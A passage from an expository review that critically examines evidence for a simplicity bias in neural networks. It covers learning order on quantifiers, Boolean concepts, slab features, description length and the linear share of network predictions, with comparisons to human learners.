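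In experiments from 2019, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik trained networks to predict whether an unknown quantifier was true of a situation, given a description of the situation and a label for the quantifier. The networks learned both "at least 4" and "at least 6 or at most 2", which is not monotone, but they reached high accuracy on unseen situations reliably sooner with "at least 4". They also learned "at most 3" sooner than the non-monotone quantifier.

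Two examples could be a coincidence, so Haberland and Steinert-Threlkeld (2025) randomly sampled a wide range of quantifiers from a grammar of mathematical expressions. As Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik describe it, they measured a quantifier's difficulty by plotting the network's loss against training time and taking the area under the curve, which is small when the loss falls quickly. This avoids having to choose an accuracy at which a quantifier counts as learned.

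They also needed a degree of monotonicity. Johnson (2021), in *Semantic Universals in Bayesian Learning of Quantifiers*, writes out a version of it. Let Q be the truth value of the quantifier in a situation, and let Q⁺ say whether the quantifier is true in that situation or in some smaller situation inside it. The upward degree is

1 − H(Q | Q⁺) / H(Q)

where H(Q) is the uncertainty about Q in bits and H(Q | Q⁺) is what remains of it once Q⁺ is known. The downward degree uses larger situations instead, and the overall degree is the higher of the two.

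Suppose there are ten objects, any number of which may be red. For "at least 4 are red", knowing Q⁺ determines Q, so the degree is 1. "At least 6 or at most 2" can always be made true by removing red from enough objects, and also by adding it to enough, so neither direction gives any information and the degree is 0. If every number of red objects from 0 to 10 is equally likely, "between 3 and 6" has a degree of about 0.34.

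Haberland and Steinert-Threlkeld found that more monotone quantifiers had smaller areas, and that the ranking of quantifiers was largely the same for LSTMs and transformers, two quite different architectures. An LSTM reads its input one item at a time and carries a memory forward, while a transformer compares all the items with one another.

Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik then ran a regression to test whether ease of learning or the length of a quantifier's shortest logical formula better predicts its degree of monotonicity. Adding ease of learning to formula length improved the prediction significantly, while adding formula length to ease of learning improved it very little. They report this result without coefficients and conclude that ease of learning is more basic than formula length.

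But the regression includes only one rival measure, and a different one might have done better. For example, average sensitivity gives the right order for the 2019 quantifiers. Each of the ten objects can be represented as a bit that is 1 if the object is red. "At least 4" changes value only between three and four red objects, and has an average sensitivity of about 1.6. "At most 3" is its negation, so it has the same average sensitivity. "At least 6 or at most 2" changes value in two places, and has an average sensitivity of about 3.2. The experiments therefore give no reason to prefer ease of learning to every independent measure.

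### The invariance thesis

Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik generalize from the agreement between LSTMs and transformers. They propose that the order of meanings from easiest to hardest to learn is the same for all sufficiently general learners, although some need more training than others, and that the meanings of words in human languages follow this order. They call this the ease-of-learning invariance thesis. If the thesis is true, saying that a particular network learns simple meanings first is not circular, because that network could fail to follow the common order.

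They model the thesis on a theorem about Kolmogorov complexity. For any two general-purpose programming languages, there is a constant c such that the lengths of any object's shortest programs in the two languages differ by at most c. This is because a fixed program can translate one language into the other, so switching languages lengthens the shortest program by at most the length of the translator.

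The analogy is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, nothing in the training of a network corresponds to the translator, so the thesis rests on experiments rather than a comparable proof. Second, the theorem does not guarantee that two languages rank objects in the same order. If c is 100 bits, one language could give two objects lengths of 50 and 120, and the other could give them 150 and 20. The order must match only when the lengths differ by more than 2c. For functions as small as those on three bits, the theorem does not guarantee that the languages agree on which is simpler.

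Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik say that the thesis is false unless it is restricted. "No free lunch" theorems show that no learner is best for every target, and across all possible meanings, learners with different biases will follow different orders. They therefore limit the thesis to natural meanings and to general-purpose learners that could plausibly resemble human ones. They call identifying these the central problem of their programme.

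The thesis is circular if a learner counts as sufficiently general only when it follows the common order, or if a set of meanings counts as natural only when learners agree on it. To avoid this, the learners and the meanings must be specified before the orders are compared. The restriction to natural meanings matters because even networks of the same architecture failed to agree on the striped patches.

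Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik also argue that ease of learning, unlike formula length and Kolmogorov complexity, doesn't require choosing a language or an encoding first. One of their own experiments counts against this, because how easily the networks learned depended on the encoding. "Not all squares are red" is a claim about squares alone, but checking "not only squares are red" requires looking at other shapes. Languages have simple determiners that work like the first and apparently none that work like the second, yet the networks learned both at the same rate. Ramotowska, van Maanen and Szymanik (2026), in *Adult learning of a novel quantifier tracks semantic universals*, point out that the encoding of the situations forced this result by making the two quantifiers effectively symmetric.

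### Why agreement among networks is weak evidence

Different learners may follow the same order because the order comes from the material or because the learners share biases. LSTMs and transformers have different architectures, but in these experiments both are neural networks that learn by gradient descent. So are ResNet-50 and AlexNet, which are also both convolutional. Both explanations predict that such learners will agree, so their agreement is little help in deciding which is correct. The agreement meets Meehl's criterion that an effect should carry over to new situations, but only within one family of learners.

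Some evidence suggests that the shared setup matters. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* describes earlier work in which examples that are easy to learn from an ordinary random start became much harder from a specially constructed one. The order in which networks learned photographs held across the optimizers Hacohen and colleagues tried, but changing the optimizer can reverse the order in which a network learns two features. Agreement with a different kind of learner would be much better evidence.

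Hacohen and colleagues made such a comparison on CIFAR-10 with AdaBoost, which combines many weak classifiers, adding them one at a time and giving more weight to the examples that the previous ones got wrong. They used up to 100 linear classifiers and scored each image by how early the combination got it right. The correlation between this order and a convolutional network's was 0.35. When they gave AdaBoost features from a network already trained on ImageNet instead of raw pixels, it became far more accurate, but the correlation fell to 0.05.

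These figures are far below the 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, and Hacohen and colleagues conclude that the order is not a property of the data alone. The comparison is imperfect because AdaBoost is designed to focus on its past mistakes, so adding a classifier is not much like taking a training step. The version with ready-made features also changes the input along with the learner. Even so, anyone defending a thesis about all general learners has to explain why AdaBoost ranks the images so differently, or give a reason to exclude it that doesn't depend on the ranking.

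Mangalam and Prabhu (2019) found that deep networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 first learn the examples that shallow models can also classify correctly, and only then the harder ones, according to *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022). Their shallow models included random forests, which combine many decision trees and don't use gradient descent.

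This is consistent with the AdaBoost result, because the two studies asked different questions. Mangalam and Prabhu asked which examples a shallow model gets right after training, while Hacohen and colleagues asked in what order AdaBoost learns them. The network also learned most of the images that AdaBoost learned, and the sets can overlap even if the orders differ. The overlap is the more useful finding for the circularity problem, because researchers can apply the standard "a random forest can classify it" before training the deep network. However, this standard only sorts examples into two groups and doesn't give a full order.

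Johnson tested a third kind of learner on quantifiers. It starts with a probability for every formula in a small logical language, lower for longer formulas, and updates the probabilities after each example. It learned nearly all the quantifiers within about ten examples and showed no clear preference for monotone ones. Johnson concedes that the setup could not settle the matter, and the learner was so fast that there was little order to observe. The exceptions were quantifiers such as "the first 3", which the language could not express because it had no terms for position. Which quantifiers were hard for this learner therefore depended on the terms Johnson had put into the language.

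### Comparisons with people

The invariance thesis matters most for human learners. Ramotowska and colleagues taught 372 adults the invented word "gleeb", in sentences such as "Gleeb of the squares are red". Each person learned one of eight meanings from 84 trials with feedback, then took a 12-trial test without feedback, on which guessing would score 50%. The table compares their test accuracy with how quickly Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik's networks learned similar quantifiers.

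| Comparison | Networks | People |
|---|---|---|
| Upward monotone or not monotone | "at least 4" faster than "at least 6 or at most 2" | "at least 3" 81%, "between 3 and 6" 67% |
| Downward monotone or not monotone | "at most 3" faster than "at least 6 or at most 2" | "at most 2" 67%, "between 3 and 6" 67% |
| Number alone or position too | "at least 3" faster than "the first 3" and "the last 3" | 81%, against 70% and 70% |
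| Start or end of the row | "the first 3" faster than "the last 3" | 70% and 70% |
| One kind of shape or others too | "not all" and "not only" equally fast | "not all" 67%, "not only" 53% |

Upward monotone quantifiers are easier for both people and networks, and quantifiers that depend on position are harder for both. The effect of position was no longer significant in people once Ramotowska and colleagues took learning strategies into account. People and networks differ in the other three comparisons. "At most 2" is the negation of "at least 3", so the two have the same average sensitivity, but people did much worse on "at most 2". Ramotowska and colleagues trace part of the difficulty to displays with no objects of the named colour, on which accuracy was only 50%. People scored 58% on "an even number", which is parity, lower than on any other meaning that depends only on a count.

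Even the agreements are hard to interpret, because the adults all spoke English. Many of those who failed to work out the meaning guessed "most", "some" or "half", so they seem to have been looking for a familiar word. Meanings that resemble English determiners could be easier for that reason alone. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik use networks to avoid this problem. Experiments on baboons avoid it too, and Ramotowska and colleagues cite one in which baboons learned rules without gaps, such as "2, 3 or 4", more easily than rules with gaps, such as "1, 2 or 4". This is some of the better evidence for a preference that is not confined to neural networks, although it concerns gaps and not monotonicity.

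*Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) compared people with networks as they learned which three plants belong to each of eight planets, where some plants belong to several planets. The optimal constant solution is the best a learner can do while ignoring the planet, which is to always give the same answer, based on how common each plant is. Networks moved towards this solution before they began to tell the planets apart. Ten people who trained over three days made the same kind of mistake at first, choosing the most widely shared plants even for planets where those plants did not belong, and 46 people recruited online did the same.

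Learners can master the task without going through this phase, as linear networks did when they had no bias terms, the adjustable constants that a layer adds to its output. So it is informative that people go through it. But nearly every measure of simplicity puts a constant function first, because its average sensitivity is zero and its description is about as short as a function's can be. People and networks could therefore both start with a constant function and then learn everything else in different orders. They may also start there for different reasons. Rubruck and colleagues could produce the early phase in networks either with bias terms or with inputs that resemble one another, but they could not determine from their experiment what causes it in people.

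## Experiments on tasks whose complexity is set in advance

The constant function ranks as simplest on nearly every measure, so the fact that a network learns it first doesn't show which measure of simplicity, if any, the network follows. To test a measure, an experimenter can choose it independently of training, build features or functions that differ on it, and only then train a network. Because the ranking is set before training, the results can contradict it. If the network favors the feature with the higher complexity score, it has no simplicity bias in that sense.

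### Features that need one cut or several

Shah and colleagues built the best-known tasks of this kind in 2020. Each input is a point with 50 coordinates, and each coordinate is a feature that determines the label by itself. In a linear feature, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples between −1 and −0.1, so a single threshold separates them. The two labels alternate across five bands in a "5-slab" feature and across seven in a "7-slab" feature. Measured by the number of linear pieces, the complexity of these three kinds of feature is 1, 4 and 6 respectively.

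The dataset LMS-5 has one linear feature and 49 5-slab features, and MS-(5,7) has one 5-slab feature and 49 7-slab features. Shah and colleagues rotated the data at random so that no feature lined up with a single input of the network, and trained fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. They then shuffled features across examples to see which ones the networks relied on. They scored the results by AUC, which is 1.0 when a network ranks every positive example above every negative one and about 0.5 when its ranking is no better than chance.

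Shuffling only the simplest feature reduced the AUC to about 0.5, while shuffling all 49 complex features but not the simplest one left it at 1.0. The networks therefore relied entirely on the feature that is simplest by piece count and ignored 49 others that were just as predictive. The complex features were not too hard to learn, since the same networks reached 100% accuracy with them when the simple feature was absent. The result held for three optimizers (SGD, Adam and RMSProp), four activation functions, and initial weights scaled by factors from 0.1 to 10.

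The result on MS-(5,7) is more informative than the one on LMS-5. In LMS-5, the linear feature is correlated with the label and the slab features are not, because their bands lie symmetrically around zero, so a network that simply picked up correlations would also use the linear feature. In MS-(5,7) no single feature is correlated with the label, and the networks still used only the 5-slab. But fitting seven bands into the same range as five also makes them narrower (about 0.11 wide instead of 0.24) and makes them alternate at a higher frequency. Piece count, band width and frequency all rank the two features the same way, so the experiment can't show which of them affects the network's preference.

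Shah and colleagues also trained networks on data where all the features were 5-slabs, and so had the same piece count. Networks with different random starts relied on different features. When one feature was linear and the rest were 7-slabs, every network relied on the linear one, even when it was noisy. This comparison is a useful control because it shows that the networks all relied on the same feature only when that feature had the lowest piece count.

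The preference can also reduce accuracy. In another dataset, 10% of the examples fell in a zone where the linear feature carried no information about the label, so a classifier that used only this feature could reach at most 95%. A classifier that used any one of the 49 seven-slab features could reach 100%. Shah and colleagues tried six sizes of network, with 180 combinations of settings for each, and even the best networks scored only 94% to 95% on new data. Those networks scored 98% to 99.9% on the training data, so they had memorized many of the ambiguous examples instead of using a feature that would have classified them correctly.

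The same paper introduced the images that join a digit to a vehicle. These images are a weaker test because nobody counted linear pieces for the two halves. The halves may also differ in predictivity, since a network trained on the vehicle photographs alone reached only 95.4% accuracy.

### Relying on a feature and learning it first

The shuffling test examines finished networks rather than the order in which they learn features. One of Shah and colleagues' own experiments shows why the difference matters. They trained a network on only 7-slab features until it classified perfectly, then mixed its weights with random ones in various proportions. They used each mixture as the starting point for training on data that also contained a linear feature.

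When at least half of the mixture was random, the network switched from relying on slabs to relying only on the linear feature after this second round of training. Networks that started closer to the slab solution still relied partly on slabs, but much less than before. Even a network that started with the unmixed slab weights came to use the linear feature as well. A network can therefore end up relying on the simple feature even if it learned a complex one first.

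Shah and colleagues prove a theorem about the order in which a network with one hidden layer learns features. The input has d coordinates, of which one is linear, one is a 3-slab and the rest are noise. After a number of training steps that does not grow with d, the error on new data is very small. By then the weights on the linear coordinate are roughly √d times larger than those on the slab coordinate, which have barely moved from their starting values. So in this setting the network learns the simple feature first. The theorem holds even if the linear feature separates the labels by a much smaller gap than the slab does, so the order isn't just determined by which feature has the wider gap. But the theorem covers only this one pair of features, and only the linear one is correlated with the label.

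### Boolean concepts in people

Bands along a line are artificial features, and the piece count doesn't extend easily to other tasks. Boolean functions offer a much larger set of tasks with a known complexity, because one can list every function on a few bits and look for the shortest formula for each. Psychologists used them to study people long before anyone did the same with networks.

In 1961 Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins studied concepts that pick out four of the eight objects defined by three yes-or-no properties. There are six types of such concepts if those that differ only by swapping or reversing properties count as the same. People found type I easiest, then type II, then types III, IV and V about equally hard, and type VI hardest. Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, noticed that the lengths of the concepts' formulas, written using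 only AND, OR and NOT, followed the same order. Length is again the number of mentions of a property.

Feldman found the formulas with heuristics because exact search is intractable in general. Concepts this small can be searched by hand, and in two cases this gives shorter formulas than Feldman's. The table compares Feldman's lengths with the true minimum and with the minimum in a language that also has XOR.

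| Type | Example, with properties a, b and c | Feldman's length | Shortest with AND, OR, NOT | Shortest with XOR added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | not a | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| II | a and b both present or both absent | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| III | not b if c is present, not a if it is absent | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| IV | at most one of a, b and c | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| V | a present exactly when b and c both are | 6 | 6 | 3 |
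| VI | an even number of a, b and c (parity) | 10 | 10 | 3 |

Feldman's lengths exactly match the order of difficulty for people. The true minimum lengths still put type I first and type VI last, but they are the same for types II and III, although people find type III harder. In the language with XOR, type VI is shorter than types III and IV, even though people find it the hardest.

Feldman then tested 41 types of concept with three or four properties. People saw pictures of "amoebas" whose nuclei varied in shape, size, shading and number. They studied the examples and non-examples of a made-up species for a fixed time, then sorted all the amoebas from memory. They were less accurate on concepts with longer formulas, and more accurate when the species was the smaller of the two groups. Together, these two effects explained about half of the variation in accuracy. Within each of the six families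 of concepts, where the number of properties and the size of the smaller group are fixed, formula length alone explained between 37% and 98% of the variation.

### The same test on networks

In *Neural Networks Track the Logical Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, Carcassi and Szymanik (2022) ran this test on networks for every concept that four properties can define. Four properties distinguish 16 objects, and a concept is any set of these objects, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 concepts. They used Adam to train 25 small networks on each concept, about 1.6 million in all. Each network had two hidden layers of 16 units. They measured effort as the average loss over all of training, which amounts to the area under the loss curve used for quantifiers. This test comes closer to learning order than Shah and colleagues' test does, because it compares how fast the same kind of learner learns different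 functions.

To avoid committing to one logical language, Carcassi and Szymanik listed nine operators, including AND, OR, NOT, XOR and NAND (which is true unless both inputs are true), and considered every set of them that can express all the concepts. After dropping sets that gave the same lengths as another set, they had 358 languages. In each language, they found the length of the shortest formula for every concept. They then compared the ranking by length with the ranking by effort using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

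The correlation was positive in all 358 languages, but it ranged from 0.22 to 0.77. Most of that variation depended on whether the language contained XOR or its negation, "if and only if". Languages without either had fairly strong correlations. Adding one of them caused a sharp drop, because parity-like concepts have short formulas in these languages but are slow for networks to learn. Within each of the two groups, languages with more operators tended to have higher correlations. Carcassi and Szymanik suspect this happens because rich languages give many concepts formulas of the same length.

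The correlation is positive in every language, so the choice of language cannot have produced it, but part of it may come from differences in how many objects belong to each concept. A network that has learned only how common the label is already has a low loss on a lopsided concept, one with very few or very many members. Its loss is 1 bit per object if 8 of the 16 objects belong to the concept, but about 0.34 bits if only one does. The average loss therefore starts out lower for lopsided concepts, however fast the network learns. Lopsided concepts also tend to have short formulas (a concept with a single member never needs more than four mentions of a property), so some correlation would appear even if networks learned all concepts equally fast. Comparing only concepts with the same number of members would remove this effect, as Feldman's families of concepts do in experiments on people.

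Each network also trained on all 16 objects, so the experiment measures how quickly networks fit a concept and cannot show whether they tend to learn the simpler of two concepts when both fit the data.

### Fixing a language in advance

How long a formula has to be depends heavily on the operators available. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik report that all nine operators together can express every one of the 65,536 concepts in at most 8 symbols. With NAND alone some concepts need 16, and with only OR and NOT some need 35. (Carcassi and Szymanik give 26 as the maximum for NAND, perhaps because the two papers count length differently.)

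Changing a language's operators can change the lengths of some formulas more than others, and this can reverse which of two concepts is simpler. Suppose the concepts are "both p and q" and "exactly one of p and q", and each operator and each letter counts as one symbol. In a language with NOT, AND, OR and NOR (which is true when both inputs are false), the shortest formula for "both" has 3 symbols and the shortest for "exactly one" has 7, so "both" is simpler. In a language with NOT, OR and XOR, "both" needs 6 symbols and "exactly one" needs 3, so "exactly one" is simpler. The invariance theorem for Kolmogorov complexity does not rule out such reversals for concepts this small.

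Suppose one researcher decides before training to use the first language, and another decides to use the second. Neither is reasoning in a circle, because each has made a claim about networks that the training runs could refute. But they will report biases of different strengths, and they will disagree about whether a network that learns "both" before "exactly one" has learned the simpler concept first. Once the language is fixed in advance, "this learner learns simple concepts first" means that the learner learns concepts roughly in order of their length in that language, but simplicity still depends on the language as well as the concept.

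Choosing the language with the better fit, 0.77 rather than 0.22, would mean using the networks' learning effort to decide which concepts count as simple. The match between simplicity and effort would then not be a discovery, because the language was chosen for that match. This is a milder form of the circularity in the order-based definition.

How mild the circularity is depends on how many languages the researcher may choose from. Choosing one of 358 languages takes about 8.5 bits, far too few to encode an arbitrary ranking of 65,536 concepts. A correlation of 0.77 can't come from the choice alone, so the fit of the best language is still some evidence about networks. If the researcher may also invent operators, there is no such limit. A language could have a one-symbol name for whichever concept the network learned first, a slightly longer name for the next, and so on, and the correlation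 would be perfect for any learner. One fair way to use the best-fitting language is to choose it using half of the concepts and report the correlation on the other half.

Another option is to take the language from a different learner, such as people. Carcassi and Szymanik (2023), in *The Boolean Language of Thought is recoverable from learning data*, used simulations to test whether this could work. Each simulated person thought in one of the 358 languages and favoured concepts with short formulas, and a simulated experimenter tried to infer the language from the person's answers. They concluded that the vast majority of the languages are recoverable in principle, but that success depends crucially on the design of the experiment. Szymanik adds in *Abstracting (in) the Language of Thought* that one design recovered most of the languages if the preference for short formulas was strong. In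 that design, each simulated person judged all 16 objects and received feedback on each, and the experimenter could test up to 250 people. But Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, describing the same study, put the success rate at well under 1% of the simulated experiments. The accounts may differ because they count different conditions.

Even if the method works, it assumes that people find concepts with short formulas easier to learn. A language recovered from people's learning therefore can't be used to test that assumption on people. It could be used to test the same assumption on networks, since it was chosen without any information about them.

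Average sensitivity can be defined without operators, but a researcher who chooses it because networks are slow to learn parity is again basing the definition of simplicity on what networks learn easily.

### Predicting when a network changes features

The tasks so far concern which of two features or functions is simpler. Marty and colleagues address the harder question of how much simpler a feature has to be for a network to prefer it to a more predictive one. Their two-part code favours a simple but unreliable feature on small datasets and a more predictive one on large datasets, as in the earlier example of the 10-bit shortcut.

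In one experiment, networks were shown images of handwritten digits and had to say whether each digit was 5 or more. In one version, the digit's colour matched the label in 75% of the images, while its shape always did. Networks relied on colour when they had few training images and on shape when they had many.

In a second version, Marty and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels, so that the digit's shape predicted the label only 85% of the time. Colour alone did not predict the label, but a column of pixels at the edge of each image held one of 100 patterns. Red went with the label "5 or more" for half of the patterns and "less than 5" for the other half. A network that memorized the patterns could combine them with the colour to predict every label correctly. With more training images, networks came to rely on shape, and with still more they switched to the patterns.

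Marty and colleagues then varied the noise in the features and the number of patterns. For each setting, they computed the dataset size at which an ideal compressor would switch features and compared it with the size at which trained networks did. The correlation was 0.976. The networks switched gradually, whereas the compressor, which can use only one feature at a time, switches all at once. If they are right, which feature a network prefers depends on how much training data it has.

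To compute the switching point, they needed a length in bits for a hypothesis such as "go by the colour". They did not write the rule as a program and count its symbols. Instead they shuffled every other feature, so that only colour was informative, and trained networks from scratch on larger and larger parts of the data. At each size they measured the loss, in bits, on the examples that came next. The length of the hypothesis is the total loss in excess of what the fully trained network would have had:

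length(h) ≈ Σᵢ (lossᵢ − final loss)

Suppose the loss is 1 bit per example for the first 100 examples, 0.5 bits for the next 100, and 0.1 bits from then on. The length counts only the loss above the final 0.1 bits, so it is 100 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.4 = 130 bits. A feature that takes ten times as many examples at each stage has a length of 1,300 bits. So a hypothesis is short, on this measure, if networks can learn it from few examples. Marty and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the length depends on the learner. The lengths are also measured on the same kind of network whose behaviour they are meant to predict.

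Description length measured in this way is therefore not an independent measure, although description length in a stated language is. Measuring it this way comes close to the order-based definition, with "learned from few examples" in place of "learned in few steps". The 0.976 is therefore evidence that one can measure how much data a network needs to learn each feature alone and predict from this which feature it will use when both are present. It is not evidence that networks prefer features with short descriptions in some language fixed beforehand. The prediction could easily have failed, for instance if the network had kept using colour however many images it saw. As in Bell and Sagun's experiment with pairs of image groups, a measurement made in one situation predicted the result in another, which is what Meehl asked of reinforcers.

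One part of the experiment has an independent measure of complexity, the number of patterns, which Marty and colleagues set by hand. According to their theory, more patterns should delay the switch away from shape. But any learner needs more data to memorize more patterns, even one that stores examples in a table and looks them up, so such a delay is not evidence of a preference for simple functions.

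The noisy linear feature in Shah and colleagues' data shows how much a judgment of simplicity depends on how one measures length. The linear feature left 10% of the 40,000 training examples undecided, and each of those needs 1 bit to specify its label. Relying on the linear feature therefore takes 4,000 more bits for the labels than relying on a 7-slab. As a formula, the 7-slab rule needs only five more thresholds than the linear rule and perhaps a more precise direction, which by a rough estimate adds a few hundred bits at most. A compressor that measured rules by their formulas would therefore use the 7-slab, but the networks used the linear feature.

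So the networks were not ideal compressors in that sense. They may still have been ideal compressors in Marty and colleagues' sense, if they need so many examples to learn the 7-slab that its code length for them is over 4,000 bits longer than the linear feature's. Training them on each feature separately, with growing amounts of data, would test this. If the difference were much smaller than 4,000 bits, the two-part code would have predicted wrongly even with lengths taken from the networks themselves.

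## Measuring complexity while a network trains

Researchers can also train a network on an ordinary task and measure the complexity of the function it computes at successive points in training. This tests the simplicity claim only if the measure doesn't refer to training time. Such a measure can show that a network computes a complex function early and a simple one late, as some networks do.

### Easy examples and nearby boundaries

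Arpit and colleagues ran one experiment on learning order and another on complexity. The first is the one-pass experiment behind their conjecture about easy examples. They trained a fully connected network 100 times, each time with new random initial weights and a new shuffling of the examples, and measured how often the 100 networks misclassified each of 1,000 examples. If all the examples were equally hard, chance alone would make these error rates vary with a standard deviation of at most 5 percentage points. The spread was much wider for real images, and the networks got many of them right almost every time or wrong almost every time.

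On its own, this experiment could be called circular, because it defines "easy" examples only as those the network usually gets right after one pass. The error rates don't show that these examples follow simpler patterns.

The second experiment uses a measure called the critical sample ratio. An image x is critical for a classifier f if an almost identical image x̂ gets a different label:

f(x̂) ≠ f(x), where no pixel of x̂ differs from x by more than r

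The ratio is the fraction of images in a set that are critical. Arpit and colleagues set r to 0.3 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, a change too small for a person to notice. They searched for x̂ by following the gradient in small, partly random steps, so they may have missed some critical images. A high ratio means that many images lie close to a boundary between labels. The measure resembles the sensitivity of a Boolean function, which counts the single-bit changes that alter the output.

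This experiment isn't circular, because anyone can compute the ratio for any classifier, trained or not, without knowing when in training a network reached it. The ratio could have fallen during training, but it rose. On validation images, which the network did not train on, it rose gradually and then levelled off. The pattern was the same whether the network trained on CIFAR-10, on noise images, or on real images with random labels, though the ratio was higher with noise images and random labels than with CIFAR-10.

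Not all of this is evidence of a simplicity bias. An untrained network may give nearly every image the same label, which would put its ratio close to zero, and it can't learn to tell ten classes apart without adding boundaries. Fitting random labels probably also takes more boundaries than fitting true ones, whichever the network learns first. The runs on mixed data are more informative. When Arpit and colleagues randomized between 20% and 80% of the labels, validation accuracy peaked before the network had fitted most of the training set, then fell as the network fitted the random labels and the ratio rose sharply. A network without a simplicity bias could have fitted both kinds of label at the same pace.

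The direction of change also depends on where one measures. The ratio rose and then fell on the training images, because the loss keeps pushing them away from the boundary after the network has learned to classify them.

### How much of a network's success is linear

Nakkiran and colleagues compared the network with a simple linear classifier, L, instead of giving the network a complexity score. Their measure, μ(F; L), is the part of the network's information about the label that L also supplies. They computed it at T₀, the first step at which the network has as much information about the label as L does, and divided it by the network's total information about the label, I(F; Y). A ratio of 1 means that L accounts for everything the network has learned about the label by T₀.

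A high share means little without a comparison, because any two accurate classifiers agree on most images. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore compared it with a null model, a random classifier with the same information about the label as the linear one. The null model gives the correct label with a fixed probability and guesses otherwise, so its mistakes don't depend on what is in the images. The last three rows of the table use shallow convolutional networks in place of the linear classifier.

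| Task | Simple classifier | Labels it trained on | Share explained | Share explained by null model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0–4 or 5–9 | linear | true | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, animals or objects | linear | true | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Artificial data with a wavy boundary | linear | true | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, first or last five classes | linear | the network's own at T₀ | 0.74 | 0.02 |
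| CIFAR-10, first or last five classes | 2 layers | the finished network's | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10, first or last five classes | 4 layers | the finished network's | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10, first or last five classes | 6 layers | the finished network's | 0.72 | 0.40 |

The paper's main text gives 0.80 and 0.31 as the results for the first and last five classes, but an appendix table gives them for animals and objects. The appendix is almost certainly right. The best linear classifier for the first and last five classes is only about 58% accurate. A random classifier of that accuracy would agree with an equally accurate network on 0.58² + 0.42² ≈ 51% of the images, and would account for about 0.03 of the network's success, which is much closer to 0.02 than to 0.31.

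Nakkiran and colleagues chose the linear classifier differently for the two tasks. For animals and objects, they trained it on the true labels without looking at the network. For the first and last five classes, many linear classifiers do about equally well, so they trained one to reproduce the labels that the network gave at T₀. This gives the linear classifier an advantage that the random one doesn't have. The fit could still have failed, since a linear classifier cannot imitate most functions, and they measured the result on test images. But the gap between 0.74 and 0.02 on this task overstates the evidence, and the gap between 0.80 and 0.31 on animals and objects is a fairer guide.

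Even for animals and objects, the null model is easy to beat, because different learners tend to make mistakes on the same images, while the random classifier's mistakes can fall anywhere. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training image, might also explain much more than 0.31 at the same accuracy. If it explained 0.80, the experiment would show that networks start with the images most methods get right, but would provide little evidence about linear functions in particular.

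A network can agree with a linear classifier on a set of points without being linear. Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small network on points that lay almost on a line. After a few hundred steps, its labels for those points nearly matched a linear classifier's, but its boundary was strongly curved away from them. The agreement describes the network's behaviour on the data, and a complexity measure that covers all possible inputs could give a different result.

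### From linear classifiers to shallow networks

To test Conjecture 1, which goes beyond linear functions, Nakkiran and colleagues trained an 18-layer network to distinguish the first five classes from the last five, with over 90% accuracy. They compared it throughout training with networks of two, four and six layers. In this test, a "simpler" function is one learned by a shallower network, not necessarily a linear one.

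Linear functions form a fixed class, and where a task has a single best linear classifier, any good training method will find it. The functions that a two-layer network can represent also form a fixed class, but the comparison uses only the one that SGD found when it trained the two-layer network on the finished deep network's labels. The shallow network is itself a learner, and its biases are probably much like the deep network's. The finding is therefore that a deep network first learns what shallower networks of the same kind can learn from it. This isn't circular, because it could have been false. But it partly compares one learner with another, so the measure of simplicity is less independent than in the linear case.

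The evidence is also weaker than for linear classifiers, since the null model explains 0.40 of the success in the six-layer case. The curves for the three shallow networks flatten one after another, which looks like a series of stages. Part of this pattern is automatic, because μ(F; G) can never exceed I(G; Y), so the curve for a less accurate shallow network must flatten at a lower level. The bound doesn't require a curve to follow the deep network's total information closely until then, and Nakkiran and colleagues found that the four- and six-layer networks did this less cleanly than the two-layer one.

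### Simple statistics before complex ones

In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt measure the complexity of the information a network uses rather than of the function it computes. They rank statistics by order, roughly the number of pixel values that must be multiplied to compute them. The average brightness of a pixel has order one, and the covariance between two pixels has order two.

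Refinetti and colleagues made three imitations of CIFAR-10. In the simplest, each class is a Gaussian cloud that shares only the averages and covariances of the real class. Generative networks produced the images for the other two, which also capture some higher-order statistics. They then trained copies of ResNet-18 from the same starting weights on the real photographs and on each imitation, and tested all of them on real photographs. For about 50 steps, the copy trained on Gaussian clouds was as accurate as the one trained on photographs. The other two matched the photograph-trained copy for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

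So during the first 50 steps, a network trained on real photographs does no better than it would with averages and covariances alone. If it had used edges or textures from the start, the curves would have separated at once. The same pattern appeared in a vision transformer and in a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The ImageNet result matters because random starting weights alone might have favoured low-order statistics.

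The figures of 1,000 and 2,000 steps are harder to interpret because only the Gaussian imitation stops at a definite order. A distribution with any non-zero cumulant (the statistic used here) above order two must have infinitely many. Refinetti and colleagues ranked the other two imitations by how sharp the images look and by how accurate a ResNet-18 becomes after training on them. The second criterion uses the same kind of network that they were testing, so this part of the ranking depends on the learner.

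They also studied a single artificial neuron, whose boundary between the two labels is flat at every step. The angle of this boundary depended first on the class averages, then on the covariances as well, and finally on higher-order statistics. The function stayed equally simple when measured by linear pieces, while the statistics that shaped it became more complex. A learner can therefore be biased towards simple statistics without moving from simple functions to complex ones.

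Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the experiment by training networks on real images and testing them on altered ones. One alteration adjusts the pixel values of images in one class so that their statistics match those of another class. A picture of a Pekinese adjusted to match the goldfish pictures still plainly shows a dog, with slightly redder fur. Between roughly training steps 16 and 4,096, image networks tended to label such pictures as the class they had been adjusted to match, most often around step 512.

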